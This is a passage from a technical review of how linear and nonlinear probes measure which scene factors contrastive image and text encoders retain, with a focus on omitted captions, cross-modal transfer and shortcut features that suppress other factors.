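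Cai and colleagues prove that at the lowest loss, both vectors depend only on those n factors. The distance can be zero only if the two vectors in every pair are equal. The text encoder has no access to a factor the caption omits, so if the picture's vector changed with that factor, some pairs would differ. If a caption's vector changed when the caption altered a colour, it would differ from the vector of the picture, which shows the true colour. The entropy term reaches its maximum only when the vectors are spread evenly in all n directions, which stops the encoders from outputting the same vector for everything.

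This guarantee implies that a small change in the surviving factors almost always changes the vector in a recoverable way, but two very different scenes can still share a vector. An earlier version of the paper claimed full recovery. In one of the paper's counterexamples, every caption gives two factors correctly and both encoders reach the lowest loss, yet scenes whose second factor differs by exactly half its range can get the same vector. No probe, linear or not, could then exceed an R-squared of 0.25 for that factor. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can find any of the factors.

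Oddly, the theorem also excludes a factor no matter how rarely captions alter it. A colour that is wrong in one caption in a thousand is lost as completely as one that is wrong in most. This follows from requiring the lowest possible loss with unlimited data. I doubt real encoders behave this way, since a colour word that is usually correct still helps to find the right picture. Cai and colleagues note that the losses used in practice need not have the same minimum as theirs, and test those losses separately.

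### Simulated factors, independent and correlated

The first experiment had no actual pictures or captions. Cai and colleagues drew ten factors from bell curves and fed them, with some modality-specific noise, through random invertible networks to produce "images" and "texts". They then trained a pair of encoders and fitted probes to each encoder's output. In one condition, the texts contained three of the ten factors. In another, they contained eight, and random noise altered two of those. These are the R-squared values of the linear probes, with image scores first and text scores second:

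| Texts | Factor | Independent factors | Correlated factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three factors | Mentioned | 0.96–0.98 / 1.00 | 0.98–0.99 / 1.00 |
| Three factors | Omitted | 0.01–0.04 / 0.00 | 0.10–0.42 / 0.09–0.41 |
| Eight factors, two altered | Mentioned correctly | 0.95–0.99 / 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 / 0.97–0.99 |
| Eight factors, two altered | Altered | 0.00–0.01 / 0.00 | 0.57–0.67 / 0.53–0.64 |
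| Eight factors, two altered | Omitted | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.60–0.61 |

The results closely match the theorem when the factors are independent. With correlated factors, probes could predict factors that the texts omitted or altered, in some cases quite well. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a vector that depends only on the surviving factors can still predict another factor that correlates with them. For example, if an omitted factor has a correlation of 0.8 with one surviving factor and no other connection to the rest, a probe can reach an R-squared of 0.64 from the surviving factor alone. Only a higher score would suggest that the encoder retained the omitted factor itself.

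### MPI3D-Complex

The second experiment used 460,800 small photographs covering every combination of seven independent factors: four colours, four shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three backgrounds, and 40 positions along each of two axes. The captions never mention position. In the omission experiments, they mention the colour alone, then the colour and shape, and so on up to all five remaining factors. In the alteration experiments, they mention all five, but up to four are unreliable. Each unreliable factor has a 90% chance of being replaced by a random value, which may be the original one. Since all the factors are categories, Cai and colleagues scored the probes with MCC.

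Nonlinear probes had generally high scores for the factors that captions reliably gave and low scores for the rest. For the image encoder, a low score is always a result of training, since the photograph shows every factor. The text encoder couldn't have retained a size that the caption omitted. When the captions altered the size, however, the text probe's target was the altered value stated in the caption, so a low score means that the encoder discarded a word it had received, presumably because the word didn't help to find the picture.

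Size also scored lower with a linear probe than with a nonlinear one, even when captions always gave it correctly. Colour, shape, camera height and background generally did better with linear probes. The reason may be that the encoder's output is too narrow. When captions mention colour, shape and size, the encoder has to separate 32 combinations using only three numbers. If small and large objects alternate across that space, a linear probe can't separate them with a single flat boundary.

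The low scores for omitted factors also may not fully apply to larger encoders, because the output is so narrow. Even an untrained DINOv3 preserves a lot of the picture in its 768 numbers. Cai and colleagues tried outputs of one to four numbers with captions that mention only colour. Colour was hard to predict from one number but almost perfectly predictable from two or more, while the omitted factors stayed unpredictable at every size. Lack of space is therefore a less likely cause of the low scores, but four numbers is still far fewer than CLIP's output.

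### Causal3DIdent

The third set of pictures shows a single rendered object, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight. Here some factors depend on others. The horizontal position x and vertical position y each take the values 0, 1 and 2, and the object's colour is

colour = (x + y)/6 + u/3,

where u is random and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The variance of colour has three parts, 0.0185 from x, the same from y, and 0.0093 from u. A representation that retained only x would therefore allow an R-squared of 0.40 for colour, and one that retained both positions would allow 0.80. The spotlight's position similarly allows an R-squared of 0.50 for the spotlight's colour and 0.64 for the background's.

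Cai and colleagues trained encoders on captions that mentioned the shape, then the shape and x, and so on up to seven factors. They scored continuous factors with R-squared and categories with MCC. When the captions mentioned only the shape, probes on the image encoder could predict only the shape. Once the captions included x, colour became partly predictable, although no caption mentioned it. Adding the spotlight's position made the two other colours partly predictable too. From these scores alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that the encoder had partly retained colours that the captions never mentioned.

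Cai and colleagues point out that the image and text scores for colour are not comparable. The image probes predicted a continuous hue, while the text probes chose a colour name from up to 10 options for the object, 147 for the spotlight and 954 for the background. Picking a neighbouring shade counts as a wrong answer for a text probe, but an error of the same size barely lowers an image probe's score. The text probes did worse on the spotlight and background colours than on the object's colour, perhaps partly because they had only 10,000 scenes from which to learn several hundred names.

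Altering captions also changes the target. Replacing a caption's colour word with a random one removes the correlation between colour and the object's position in the text, but not in the image. An image probe can then predict colour from position while the text probe fails, even if both encoders retained the same factors.

The experiments also depart from the theorem. Each caption used one of five sentence patterns, and probes could partly predict the pattern from the text encoder's output, although the pattern is useless for matching captions to pictures. The theorem excludes such information, but real training evidently doesn't remove all of it.

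Captions collected from the web omit far more than these. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, Cai and colleagues found that the average colour word occurs in 2.16% of captions and the average photo-editing term in 0.0118%. Two CLIP-style models trained on this collection recognised frequently mentioned kinds of concept, such as animals, better than rarely mentioned ones, such as emotions. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because emotions are also harder to see and to label.

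### Bound in each modality, but not across them

An image encoder and a text encoder can both retain a factor but represent it in ways that don't let the two be matched. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, a 2025 study by Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, found this in CLIP for binding, which means which attributes belong to which object. Their probes predict the colour of a particular object, such as the cube, in scenes with two objects. To test matching, they gave CLIP a picture and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". CLIP chooses the caption whose vector is more similar to the picture's.

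| Test | CLEVR-style shapes | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on pictures | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Probe on captions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing the caption, original CLIP | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Choosing the caption, with a linear map | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Choosing the caption, CLIP retrained | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Guessing between two captions is right 50% of the time. For the probes, the study uses a baseline of 0.12, from guessing randomly among eight colours, which is too low. If an encoder retained only which colours and shapes were present, a probe could still score about 0.56 on the CLEVR-style scenes, because it could guess between the two colours present, and both objects have the same colour in one scene in eight. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained new encoders only to report which attributes occur. Probes for the object's colour scored 0.66 on that image encoder and 0.85 on the text encoder,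 so both retain some information about which colour belongs to which shape without being trained to, especially the text encoder. CLIP's scores are still clearly higher.

The researchers multiply every caption's vector by a matrix A, the linear map in the table, before comparing it with a picture's vector. They trained A on correct captions and captions with swapped attributes, leaving CLIP unchanged. On the animal scenes, CLIP picked the right caption from all those in the dataset 6% of the time without the map and 90% of the time with it. A map trained on ordinary photographs and captions also helped on existing tests. For example, accuracy at telling correct captions from ones with swapped words rose from 0.62 to 0.74 on the SugarCrepe benchmark. This map made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

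As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes grew, the probes' accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 on images but stayed above 0.8 on captions. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that captions keep objects separate because each has its own words, whereas objects in an image can overlap.

In a further test, each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. A linear probe on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in pictures with up to 35 objects, while matching the pictures to captions did no better than guessing. The researchers take the probe's success as evidence of binding. A probe could also succeed without binding, because the number of red objects minus the number of cubes is one if there is a red sphere and zero otherwise. But the encoder would have to count very precisely for a probe to use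 that difference with 35 objects, so the researchers' interpretation is more likely.

### Testing for a shared code

High probe scores in both modalities don't show that the encoders represent a factor in the same way. Suppose an image encoder outputs two numbers. The first is 1 if the scene contains red and 0 if it doesn't, and the second does the same for cubes. A text encoder outputs the same numbers in the opposite order. Separate probes for red are perfect on both encoders. But an image probe applied to the text vectors uses the number for cubes, and its balanced accuracy for red in the invented scenes is only 0.57.

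The direct test is therefore to fit a probe on one modality and apply it to the other. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* examines a known property of CLIP-style models: their image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space. If all the text vectors are shifted far enough in the direction of the image probe's weights, the probe classifies every caption as positive, even if it ranks the captions perfectly. To avoid this problem, the experimenter can centre each modality's vectors on their own mean, or score the probe with AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The result also needs to be compared with the floors from proxy factors, because a colour probe that relies on the number of objects could transfer well between pictures and captions without either encoder retaining colour.

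Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of their image and text probes instead. The cosine similarity between the weights was 0.20 for the CLEVR-style scenes and 0.09 for the animals, and it rose to 0.75 and 0.65 after they applied the linear map. Low similarity suggests that the two encoders use different codes, but doesn't prove it. If several numbers in the vector encode the same factor, two probes can weight different ones and still agree on every scene, so applying the probe is the more reliable test.

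It is also important not to read too much into a successful linear map. Say an image probe with weights w_img and a text probe with weights w_txt both predict a factor well. Then the matrix

A = w_img w_txtᵀ / ‖w_img‖²

makes the image probe work on captions, because w_img · (A h) = w_txt · h for every caption vector h. Such a matrix always exists, so finding one adds nothing to the two separate scores. A map is informative when it works on things that played no part in fitting it. The improvement on SugarCrepe is useful evidence for this reason. Koishigarina and colleagues did not test whether the map extends to combinations of attributes missing from training, and the later work by Uselis and colleagues, which found no simple rule behind CLIP's vectors for new combinations, gives some reason to doubt it.

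CLIP's usual way of classifying images already tests transfer from text to images. Uselis and colleagues, in their work on compositional generalization, describe how a text vector, such as the one for "a photo of a cat", serves as the weights of a linear probe on image vectors without being fitted to labelled images. Some methods depend on this transfer. For example, *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) trains a classifier on CLIP's image vectors and then continues training it on text vectors.

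Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, ran the transfer test inside single image encoders. They fitted classifiers on photographs of 143 kinds of object and applied them to pictures they had made of written words, such as "horse" in various fonts. They also fitted classifiers on the pictures of words and applied them to the photographs. They compared three encoders of about a billion weights each: CLIP, DINO and MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of pictures.

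All three encoders did well within each modality. They differed mainly in how well classifiers transferred between modalities, which the separate scores don't show. On DINO and MAE, transferred classifiers stayed near chance at every layer. On CLIP, within-modality accuracy rose steeply about 40% of the way through the layers for photographs and about 60% for written words, but transfer improved noticeably only in the last tenth.

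DINO and MAE also stayed near chance when Karki and colleagues matched photographs to words by similarity, without a classifier, which suggests that a shift between photographs and words wasn't the only reason for their low transfer scores. A DINO model with seven billion weights and more training data showed measurable transfer, so some transfer is possible without training on captions.

They also matched composed pictures of fruit to written phrases such as "3 apples", "apple right of banana" and "tiny orange". CLIP's last layers did best on number, then size, and much worse on direction. All scores were low but clearly above chance. This is one of the few direct comparisons of counts and relations across modalities, but it measures how well image and text vectors match. A low score for direction therefore doesn't show whether the image vectors lack it, the text vectors lack it, or both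 retain it in different forms.

### Counting shapes from drawing code

A text can fully determine a factor without stating it. In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) wrote short programs that draw up to eight rectangles and trapeziums. Each line of a program gives the coordinates of one side of a shape, and the lines are in random order. Anyone looking at the drawing can count the rectangles, but a reader of the code has to work out which sides belong together and what angles they form. Counting words wouldn't help tell the two shapes apart.

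The researchers tested whether a language model forms better representations of such code after training with pictures by comparing Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo with versions of the same models trained to answer questions about images. At six layers of each model, they averaged the vectors over the whole program and fitted linear probes to predict the numbers of rectangles and trapeziums, each from zero to eight.

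The probes beat both guessing and the same probes on randomly initialised models, but training with pictures gave no clear advantage. The answers showed the same pattern, as models trained with pictures counted the shapes well in the drawings but did about as badly on the code as the text-only versions.

The comparison between the two kinds of model is convincing because everything else about the probes is the same, but the scores are weaker evidence that the models represent the shapes at all. Every shape has four sides, so the length of the program gives the total number of shapes. If the total is evenly spread from one to eight and each shape has an even chance of being a rectangle, the total alone predicts the number of rectangles with an R-squared of 0.54. The randomly initialised models may control for some of this, since their vectors can also reflect the program's length. Using the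 same number of shapes in every scene, say six, would remove the proxy.

A second test used two linear maps, one for vectors of the code and one for DINOv2's vectors of the drawings, trained to make matching pairs similar. The maps matched code with drawings correctly far more often than chance, again about equally well with both kinds of model.

### One score for each modality

*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* fits separate probes to photographs and captions to predict which kinds of object a photograph contains, but reports only the average of the two scores. An average is convenient for comparing training methods, but it can hide a change in one modality. An encoder pair scoring 0.90 on photographs and 0.60 on captions has the same average as one scoring 0.75 on both. Karki and colleagues likewise average the two directions of transfer,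 so a classifier that worked only from photographs to words would look the same as one that worked moderately well both ways.

Even separate scores can be misleading without each modality's limits. Suppose half of the captions in the invented scenes mention colours, and the probes for "contains red" are equally accurate on pictures and captions:

| | Pictures | Captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the probe | 0.80 | 0.80 |
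| Floor from the number of objects | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best possible accuracy | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 40% | 80% |

The text encoder retains most of the colour information it received, while the image encoder has lost more than half. Their average accuracy, also 0.80, does not show this difference.

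## Shortcuts that training leaves in the representation

If a shortcut such as colour is enough to match pictures with captions during training, an encoder can lose another factor even when every picture shows it and every caption mentions it. Probes recover little besides colour from such an encoder.

### How one factor can nearly satisfy the loss

A contrastive loss rewards a pair of encoders for making a picture's vector similar to its own caption's vector and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the batch, the group of pairs processed together. For picture i in a batch of B pairs, the most common version, InfoNCE, is

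loss = −log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / (exp(s_i1/τ) + … + exp(s_iB/τ)) ].

Here s_ij is the similarity between picture i and caption j. The temperature τ sets how much the most similar captions count relative to the rest. The fraction acts as the probability assigned to the right caption, so the loss is near zero when that probability is near 1.

Suppose a program gives each scene one of 10,000 equally likely colour schemes, puts one to five objects in it, and places a lamp to the left or right of them. It makes these choices independently, and the captions state all of them. If the encoders retain some of these factors perfectly and nothing else, they can't distinguish the right caption from K others in the batch with the same values. The best they can do is give each of these captions a probability of 1/(K + 1), for a loss of log(K + 1). With 256 pairs in a batch, the average losses are:

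| Factors retained | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.55 |
| Side of the lamp | 4.85 |
| Number of objects | 3.94 |
| Number and side | 3.26 |
| Colour scheme | 0.018 |
| Colour scheme and number | 0.0035 |
| All three | 0.0018 |

Retaining the number of objects lowers the loss by 1.60 if the encoders retain nothing else, but by only 0.014 if they already retain the colour scheme. This second reduction grows with batch size, because more scenes then share a colour scheme. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, retaining the colour scheme alone leaves a loss of 1.35, and also retaining the number of objects lowers it by 0.95.

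The calculation doesn't explain why an encoder would learn colour first. An encoder that started with number and side would still have a large loss, so training would push it towards colour anyway. But if two factors were each enough to identify almost every caption, the loss would be nearly the same with either one, and the outcome would depend on which was easier to learn.

### Easy and hard features in image classifiers

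*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) studied this choice in ordinary classifiers, before most of the work on contrastive losses. Each image in its Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images by one of these features, then fitted linear probes for all three.

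Before training, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training on one feature raised its score unless it was already at the ceiling, and lowered the scores of the other two, though they stayed above chance. When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks learned mainly the one that had been easier to decode before training, favouring colour over shape and shape over texture. In AlexNet, shape became harder to decode at some layers than it had been in the untrained network, even though shape predicted the label perfectly.

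A second experiment made the easy feature less reliable than the hard one. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. A linear model could extract the easy feature from the first half, while the hard feature in the second half required a calculation like the "same colour?" example from the section on baselines. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the network still relied mostly on the easy feature.

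Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network relied on it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. But probes could read a single entry from the second half of the list with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature but not the feature itself. An encoder of scenes could similarly retain some colour and position information without making the relation "red left of blue" available to a probe.

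### Competing features under a contrastive loss

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2021), Chen, Luo and Li tested whether learning one feature could prevent the learning of another in SimCLR, a method that trains an image encoder without labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping it and shifting its colours, and uses them as a matching pair. The colour shifts are partly there to stop the encoder from taking a shortcut and matching the copies by colour, since two crops of one picture tend to have similar colours. Without the shifts, the representations are much less useful for recognising objects.

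In one experiment, each training picture contained two handwritten digits. The first was always 20 pixels wide, and the second varied in width between training runs. The researchers then fitted linear classifiers to pictures with a single digit of each size. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Width of second digit | Small digit, τ = 0.05 | Small digit, τ = 0.2 | Second digit, τ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
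| 20 pixels | 97.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 50 pixels | 96.5 | 87.5 | 99.0 |
| 60 pixels | 88.5 | 24.9 | 99.1 |
| 80 pixels | 39.9 | 20.3 | 99.4 |

An untrained network scored about 17% on the small digit, so training at the higher temperature had taught the encoder nearly nothing about that digit. The test pictures contained no second digit that could have covered the small one. A network trained with labels stayed at 99% or above on both digits, so neither the pictures nor the architecture caused the low score. In scenes with several objects, a low score on small objects may therefore result from large objects in the training pictures.

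Chen and colleagues controlled the amount of easy information directly in two other experiments. In the first, they pasted handwritten digits onto photographs and increased the number of different digits. Probes got better at recognising the digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. In the second, they attached a random number to each picture as extra input channels, identical in both altered copies of the picture. A random number of only a few bits was enough to ruin digit recognition. A model trained to reconstruct its input was barely affected, perhaps because it still had to reproduce the digit.

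Larger batches helped, but the batch size had to grow exponentially with the number of added bits. The same is true of the colour-scheme example. Each added bit doubles the number of values the easy factor can take, so the batch must also double to keep the same number of captions indistinguishable.

### Why a lower loss can mean a worse profile

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that suppression can occur even when training reaches the lowest possible loss. By their definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. It distinguishes the feature if different values never lead to the same output. They studied vectors of length 1 and an unlimited number of non-matching examples. Up to constants, the loss is then

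L = (1/2τ) E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + E log E exp(f(x⁺)·f(x⁻)/τ),

where x and x⁺ are a matching pair and x⁻ is a random other example. The first term is zero if matching examples get the same vector. The second is smallest if the vectors spread evenly over the sphere.

Now suppose that colour and shape are independent and that each is itself an evenly spread point on such a sphere. An encoder that outputs only the colour minimises both terms, and so does one that outputs only the shape. Both encoders therefore have the same loss, although each suppresses a feature that the other retains. Real features are not spread like this, and the output in this example can represent only one of them. The result shows that a low loss does not guarantee a complete representation, but it does not show how often training suppresses a feature.

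Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 encoders on Trifeature with different settings. Encoders with a lower loss tended to have better linear probes for colour but worse ones for shape and texture. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore tend to give worse probes for shape and texture.

The settings that made matching harder reversed this pattern. With a low temperature, or with more non-matching examples that resembled the picture, probes improved on shape and texture but got worse on colour. A second theorem explains the trade-off. If all the examples being compared share some features, any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses those features, because they do not help to find the match. In the colour-scheme example, filling each batch with scenes that share a scheme would make the number of objects fully useful for matching again, but colour would no longer help.

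Their remedy, implicit feature modification, shifts the vectors during training to weaken whatever currently separates the matching example from the others. For vectors of length 1, this lowers the matching pair's similarity by a fixed ε and raises every other similarity by ε. The encoder must then use additional differences to reach the same loss. They train on an equal mix of this loss and the ordinary one and report less suppression and better results on photographs and medical images.

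### Marking pictures and captions with the same identifier

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added a meaningless identifier to each picture and its captions, so that the identifier alone was enough to match them. They then fine-tuned CLIP on the marked pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models learned mainly the identifier, even though CLIP had already been trained on hundreds of millions of ordinary pairs.

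The test was to find the right caption for a picture and the right picture for a caption, with and without identifiers. This measures whether the two encoders still match on ordinary content. If they don't, the picture's vector may have lost that content, or it may retain it in a form that the caption's vector doesn't share. Linear probes on each encoder would distinguish these cases.

Bleeker and colleagues tried two remedies, implicit feature modification and an added training task that requires the model to preserve more of the caption's content. Both improved matching, but neither restored it to the level of models trained without identifiers.

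They also point out that captions of the same picture can differ. If one mentions boats and a red car, and another mentions boats and a car on a street, the encoders can match both perfectly only by dropping "red" and "on a street". A factor that only some captions mention may therefore be lost even without an obvious shortcut.

### What the matching pairs share

The choice of matching pairs determines which factors can help a model match them. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides a picture's factors into content, which is the same in both members of a pair, and style, which may change between them. For example, if one copy of a picture shows a red cube and the other shows the cube in a random colour, colour is style. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training isolates the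 content and discards the style.

This theorem and the one by Robinson and colleagues reach different conclusions about whether an encoder retains everything that a pair shares because their assumptions about the output size differ. In the content theorem for contrastive training, the output has as many dimensions as the content, while in the suppression theorem it has room for only one feature. A factor can therefore disappear either because the pairs don't share it or because they share something else that is sufficient for the training objective.

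Trifeature also tests these differences. In *SynCo*, Yarici and AlRegib (2026) treat two pictures as two modalities. In one training set, the paired pictures have the same shape but unrelated textures. Probes then predict the common shape, which is shared information, and the texture of the first picture, which is unique to it. In a second training set, a fixed table links each of the ten textures to one colour, and the second picture always has the colour linked to the first picture's texture. The probe has to tell pairs that follow the table from pairs that don't, which requires joint information from both pictures.

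| Training method | Shared shape (%) | Unique texture (%) | Joint match (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the two pictures | 100.0 | 11.6 | 50.0 |
| Also match altered copies of each picture | 99.7 | 86.9 | 50.0 |
| CoMM, which combines both pictures in one vector | 99.9 | 86.6 | 71.6 |
| SynCo | 99.9 | 90.2 | 77.6 |
| Guessing | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Plain matching nearly eliminated the unique texture. Texture could not have helped to match those pictures, so an easier factor did not suppress it. Adding altered copies of the same picture made texture useful, and its score rose to 86.9%.

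A joint score of 50% doesn't establish that the separate vectors lack information about the textures and colours. SynCo predicts the combined vector linearly from the vectors of the separate pictures, subtracts the prediction, and adds a contrastive loss on the remainder. Linear probes on the separate vectors, joined end to end, scored exactly 50%. But following the table is a nonlinear property, like two objects having the same colour, so a linear probe would fail even on a perfect list of the textures and colours. When Yarici and AlRegib replaced the linear predictor with more flexible ones, linear probes on the predictions scored between 60% and 71%. These predictions depended only on the separate vectors, so in those runs the vectors did contain information about the match.

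### How much of the embedding comes from the scene

The choice of matching pairs can also change how much of a vector depends on the scene. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained the same text encoder in three ways on a dataset of photographs with five captions each. The first way used two captions of one photograph as a matching pair, the second used two damaged copies of one caption, and the third predicted the next word. The first two are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict one input's vector from a related input's vector instead of reconstructing the input.

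Two captions of one photograph usually share the scene but not the wording, while two damaged copies of one caption share both. An encoder trained on the copies can therefore use the wording to match them. To measure this, the researchers averaged the vectors of the captions of each photograph and compared the variation between photographs with the variation within them. After rescaling the vectors' 32 leading directions to equal variance, they calculated

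ρ = (√c₁ + … + √c₃₂) / 32,

where the c's are the shares of variance that the scene explains, along suitably chosen directions. The result was 0.804 for different captions, 0.655 for damaged copies and 0.608 for next-word prediction.

Because of the square roots, ρ is not itself a share of variance. The average of the c's lies between ρ² and ρ, so the scene explains 65% to 80% of the variance in the first encoder, 43% to 66% in the second and 37% to 61% in the third. This measure resembles reverse R-squared, except that it uses the whole scene instead of a list of factors. It shows how much the representation varies with the wording rather than the scene, but finding out which parts of the scene the encoder retained still requires probes for individual factors.

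### When prediction selects sets of factors

A JEPA can also learn from a sequence by predicting the vector of the next observation. Earlier accounts held that such an encoder keeps factors it can predict and drops those it can't. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that it selects a set of factors together. Let Y_t(S) be the values of the factors in set S at time t. In their analysis, an ideally trained encoder retains the set with the largest

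I(Y_t(S); Y_{t+1}(S)),

among the sets that fit its output, where I is mutual information.

Suppose a traffic light turns red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now. Neither the light nor the cyclist alone gives any information about its own future, because each light is independent of the last and each move depends on a new light. Together they give one bit, since the current light determines the cyclist's next move. An encoder with room for both could therefore benefit from retaining the light, even though it can never predict the light's next color. But two independent yes-or-no factors that never change within a sequence give two bits about their future, so they would displace the light and the cyclist if the output had room for only one of these pairs.

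Levy and colleagues tested this on collages of small photographs, using encoders that output only three numbers. Probes detected a random two-valued light more accurately when the light more strongly influenced which photograph changed next. In another experiment, two pairs of photographs competed for the limited space. Making one pair more predictable improved the probes for that pair and worsened the probes for the other, although nothing about the other pair had changed. The researchers tested only the direction of these effects, in encoders far smaller than those in practical use. A factor can therefore score low for reasons unrelated to the factor itself, and removing one factor from training may affect others that it helped to predict.

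### Reading a profile

In this example, a pair of encoders is trained on the invented scenes, which contain one to five coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders in a row. The scores below for the trained and untrained image encoders are also invented. The last column gives the calculated scores achievable using only a perfect list of the colours present.

| Factor and score | Trained | Untrained | Colour list alone |
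| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains red, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Contains a cube, balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Number of objects, R² | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Pairs with red left of blue, R² | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The colours present are a proxy for the other three factors, and all four of the trained encoder's scores are close to those of the colour list. The encoder may therefore appear to retain number fairly well and the other two factors a little only because it retains colour very well. The rise in the relation score from 0.22 to 0.29 is not evidence that training taught the encoder anything about order.

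At least four explanations could account for a linear probe that recovers colour well and the other factors poorly. Colour may have been a shortcut during training that left little reason to retain the other factors. Almost any network may make colour available to a linear probe, while the other factors are hard for this architecture. The training captions may have omitted the other factors. Or the encoder may retain them in a nonlinear code.

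The untrained encoder's scores suggest that the second explanation is incomplete. Training raised the colour score by 0.18 but lowered the scores for shape and number, so the architecture can make shape and number more accessible than they are after training. If the untrained encoder had also scored 0.97 on colour and 0.66 on shape, the profile would have been little evidence of what training does.

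The quickest way to test the third explanation is to read the training captions. Captions such as "a red cube, a blue sphere" don't omit shape, number or order. To test the fourth, the experimenter can fit a nonlinear probe. If it recovers shape much better from the trained vectors than from the untrained ones, the linear score was misleading. If it also fails, and the captions are complete, a shortcut becomes the most likely explanation, but the profile still can't establish that colour caused the loss of the other attributes.

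### Retraining without the suspected factor

The decisive test is to make colour useless for matching, retrain the encoders from scratch, and fit the same probes. The experimenter can remove colour by drawing every object in the same grey and deleting the colour words, or randomise it by leaving the pictures alone and replacing each colour word in the captions with a random one. Randomising is usually better for this comparison because the original and retrained image encoders have then trained on the same pictures, so she can probe both on the same coloured test scenes. An encoder trained only on grey pictures might do badly on coloured ones just because they are unfamiliar.

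The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Shape, number and relation after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| Colour was a shortcut | At least one rises clearly above both earlier encoders |
| Colour is merely easy | Little change |
| Captions omit the rest | Little change until the captions include it |
| Nonlinear code | Unclear, because the new code may be nonlinear too |

If the captions contained only colours, randomising the colours would leave nothing to match, and the loss would stay near log B, where B is the batch size (5.55 for batches of 256). A loss near this value is another sign of the third explanation. The last row is the reason to run the nonlinear probe first.

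The new score for "contains red" should fall, but not necessarily to 0.50, since the number of objects alone is enough to reach 0.66. The experimenter should also repeat the original training with new seeds, since the scores might differ between runs anyway. As a second control, she could randomise a factor that she doesn't suspect, such as size. If the score for shape improves just as much, the improvement has little to do with colour.

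Probe accuracy for shape might improve while accuracy for the relation stays low. Shape may then have replaced colour as the shortcut, which would fit the order of preference that Hermann and Lampinen found. She can randomise the shape words as well and train a third time. If accuracy for the relation rises only then, either colour or shape alone was enough to suppress it. If it never rises, the encoder may be unable to learn the relation from these captions, even without those shortcuts.

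In the experiments with digits, researchers applied the same logic in reverse by adding an easy feature and retraining. They could also vary the amount, which is a strength because a steady decline in one score as the competing feature grows is more convincing than a single comparison. An experimenter with a scene generator can do the same by randomising 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the colour words.

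Retraining a large published encoder usually takes too much compute. Fine-tuning a copy on scenes with random colour words takes less, but the result is weaker evidence about the original training. If a probe then decodes shape more accurately, the encoder can learn shape when colour doesn't help, but shape may have been poorly represented in the original for another reason.

### The angle between task and shortcut

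A shortcut can also develop when someone fine-tunes a language model for a task. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, asks whether the directions of two linear probes can reveal it. One probe predicts the task label and the other predicts the shortcut. With weights w_task and w_short, the measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

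|w_task · w_short| / (‖w_task‖ ‖w_short‖).

When the shortcut's direction is at a right angle to the task probe's direction, the cosine between them is 0, and moving a vector along the shortcut's direction leaves the task probe's output unchanged. When the cosine is 0.28, a step of length 1 along the shortcut's direction moves the vector 0.28 along the task's direction, so changing the shortcut could change the predicted label.

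Singh fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to tell positive from negative film reviews. In one version of the data, negative reviews were in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2". A third experiment used a natural shortcut, the number of words two sentences share, in the task of judging whether one follows from the other.

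When 99% of the training reviews had the capitalisation shortcut, Llama's accuracy on unmarked reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. In a later comparison with more training data, the cosines for this shortcut at the end of training were 0.28 and 0.23. For the speaker labels, they were below 0.01. Two random directions in Llama's 2,048-dimensional vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Probes could still read the speaker labels easily, so a probe score alone would have shown only that both shortcuts were present.

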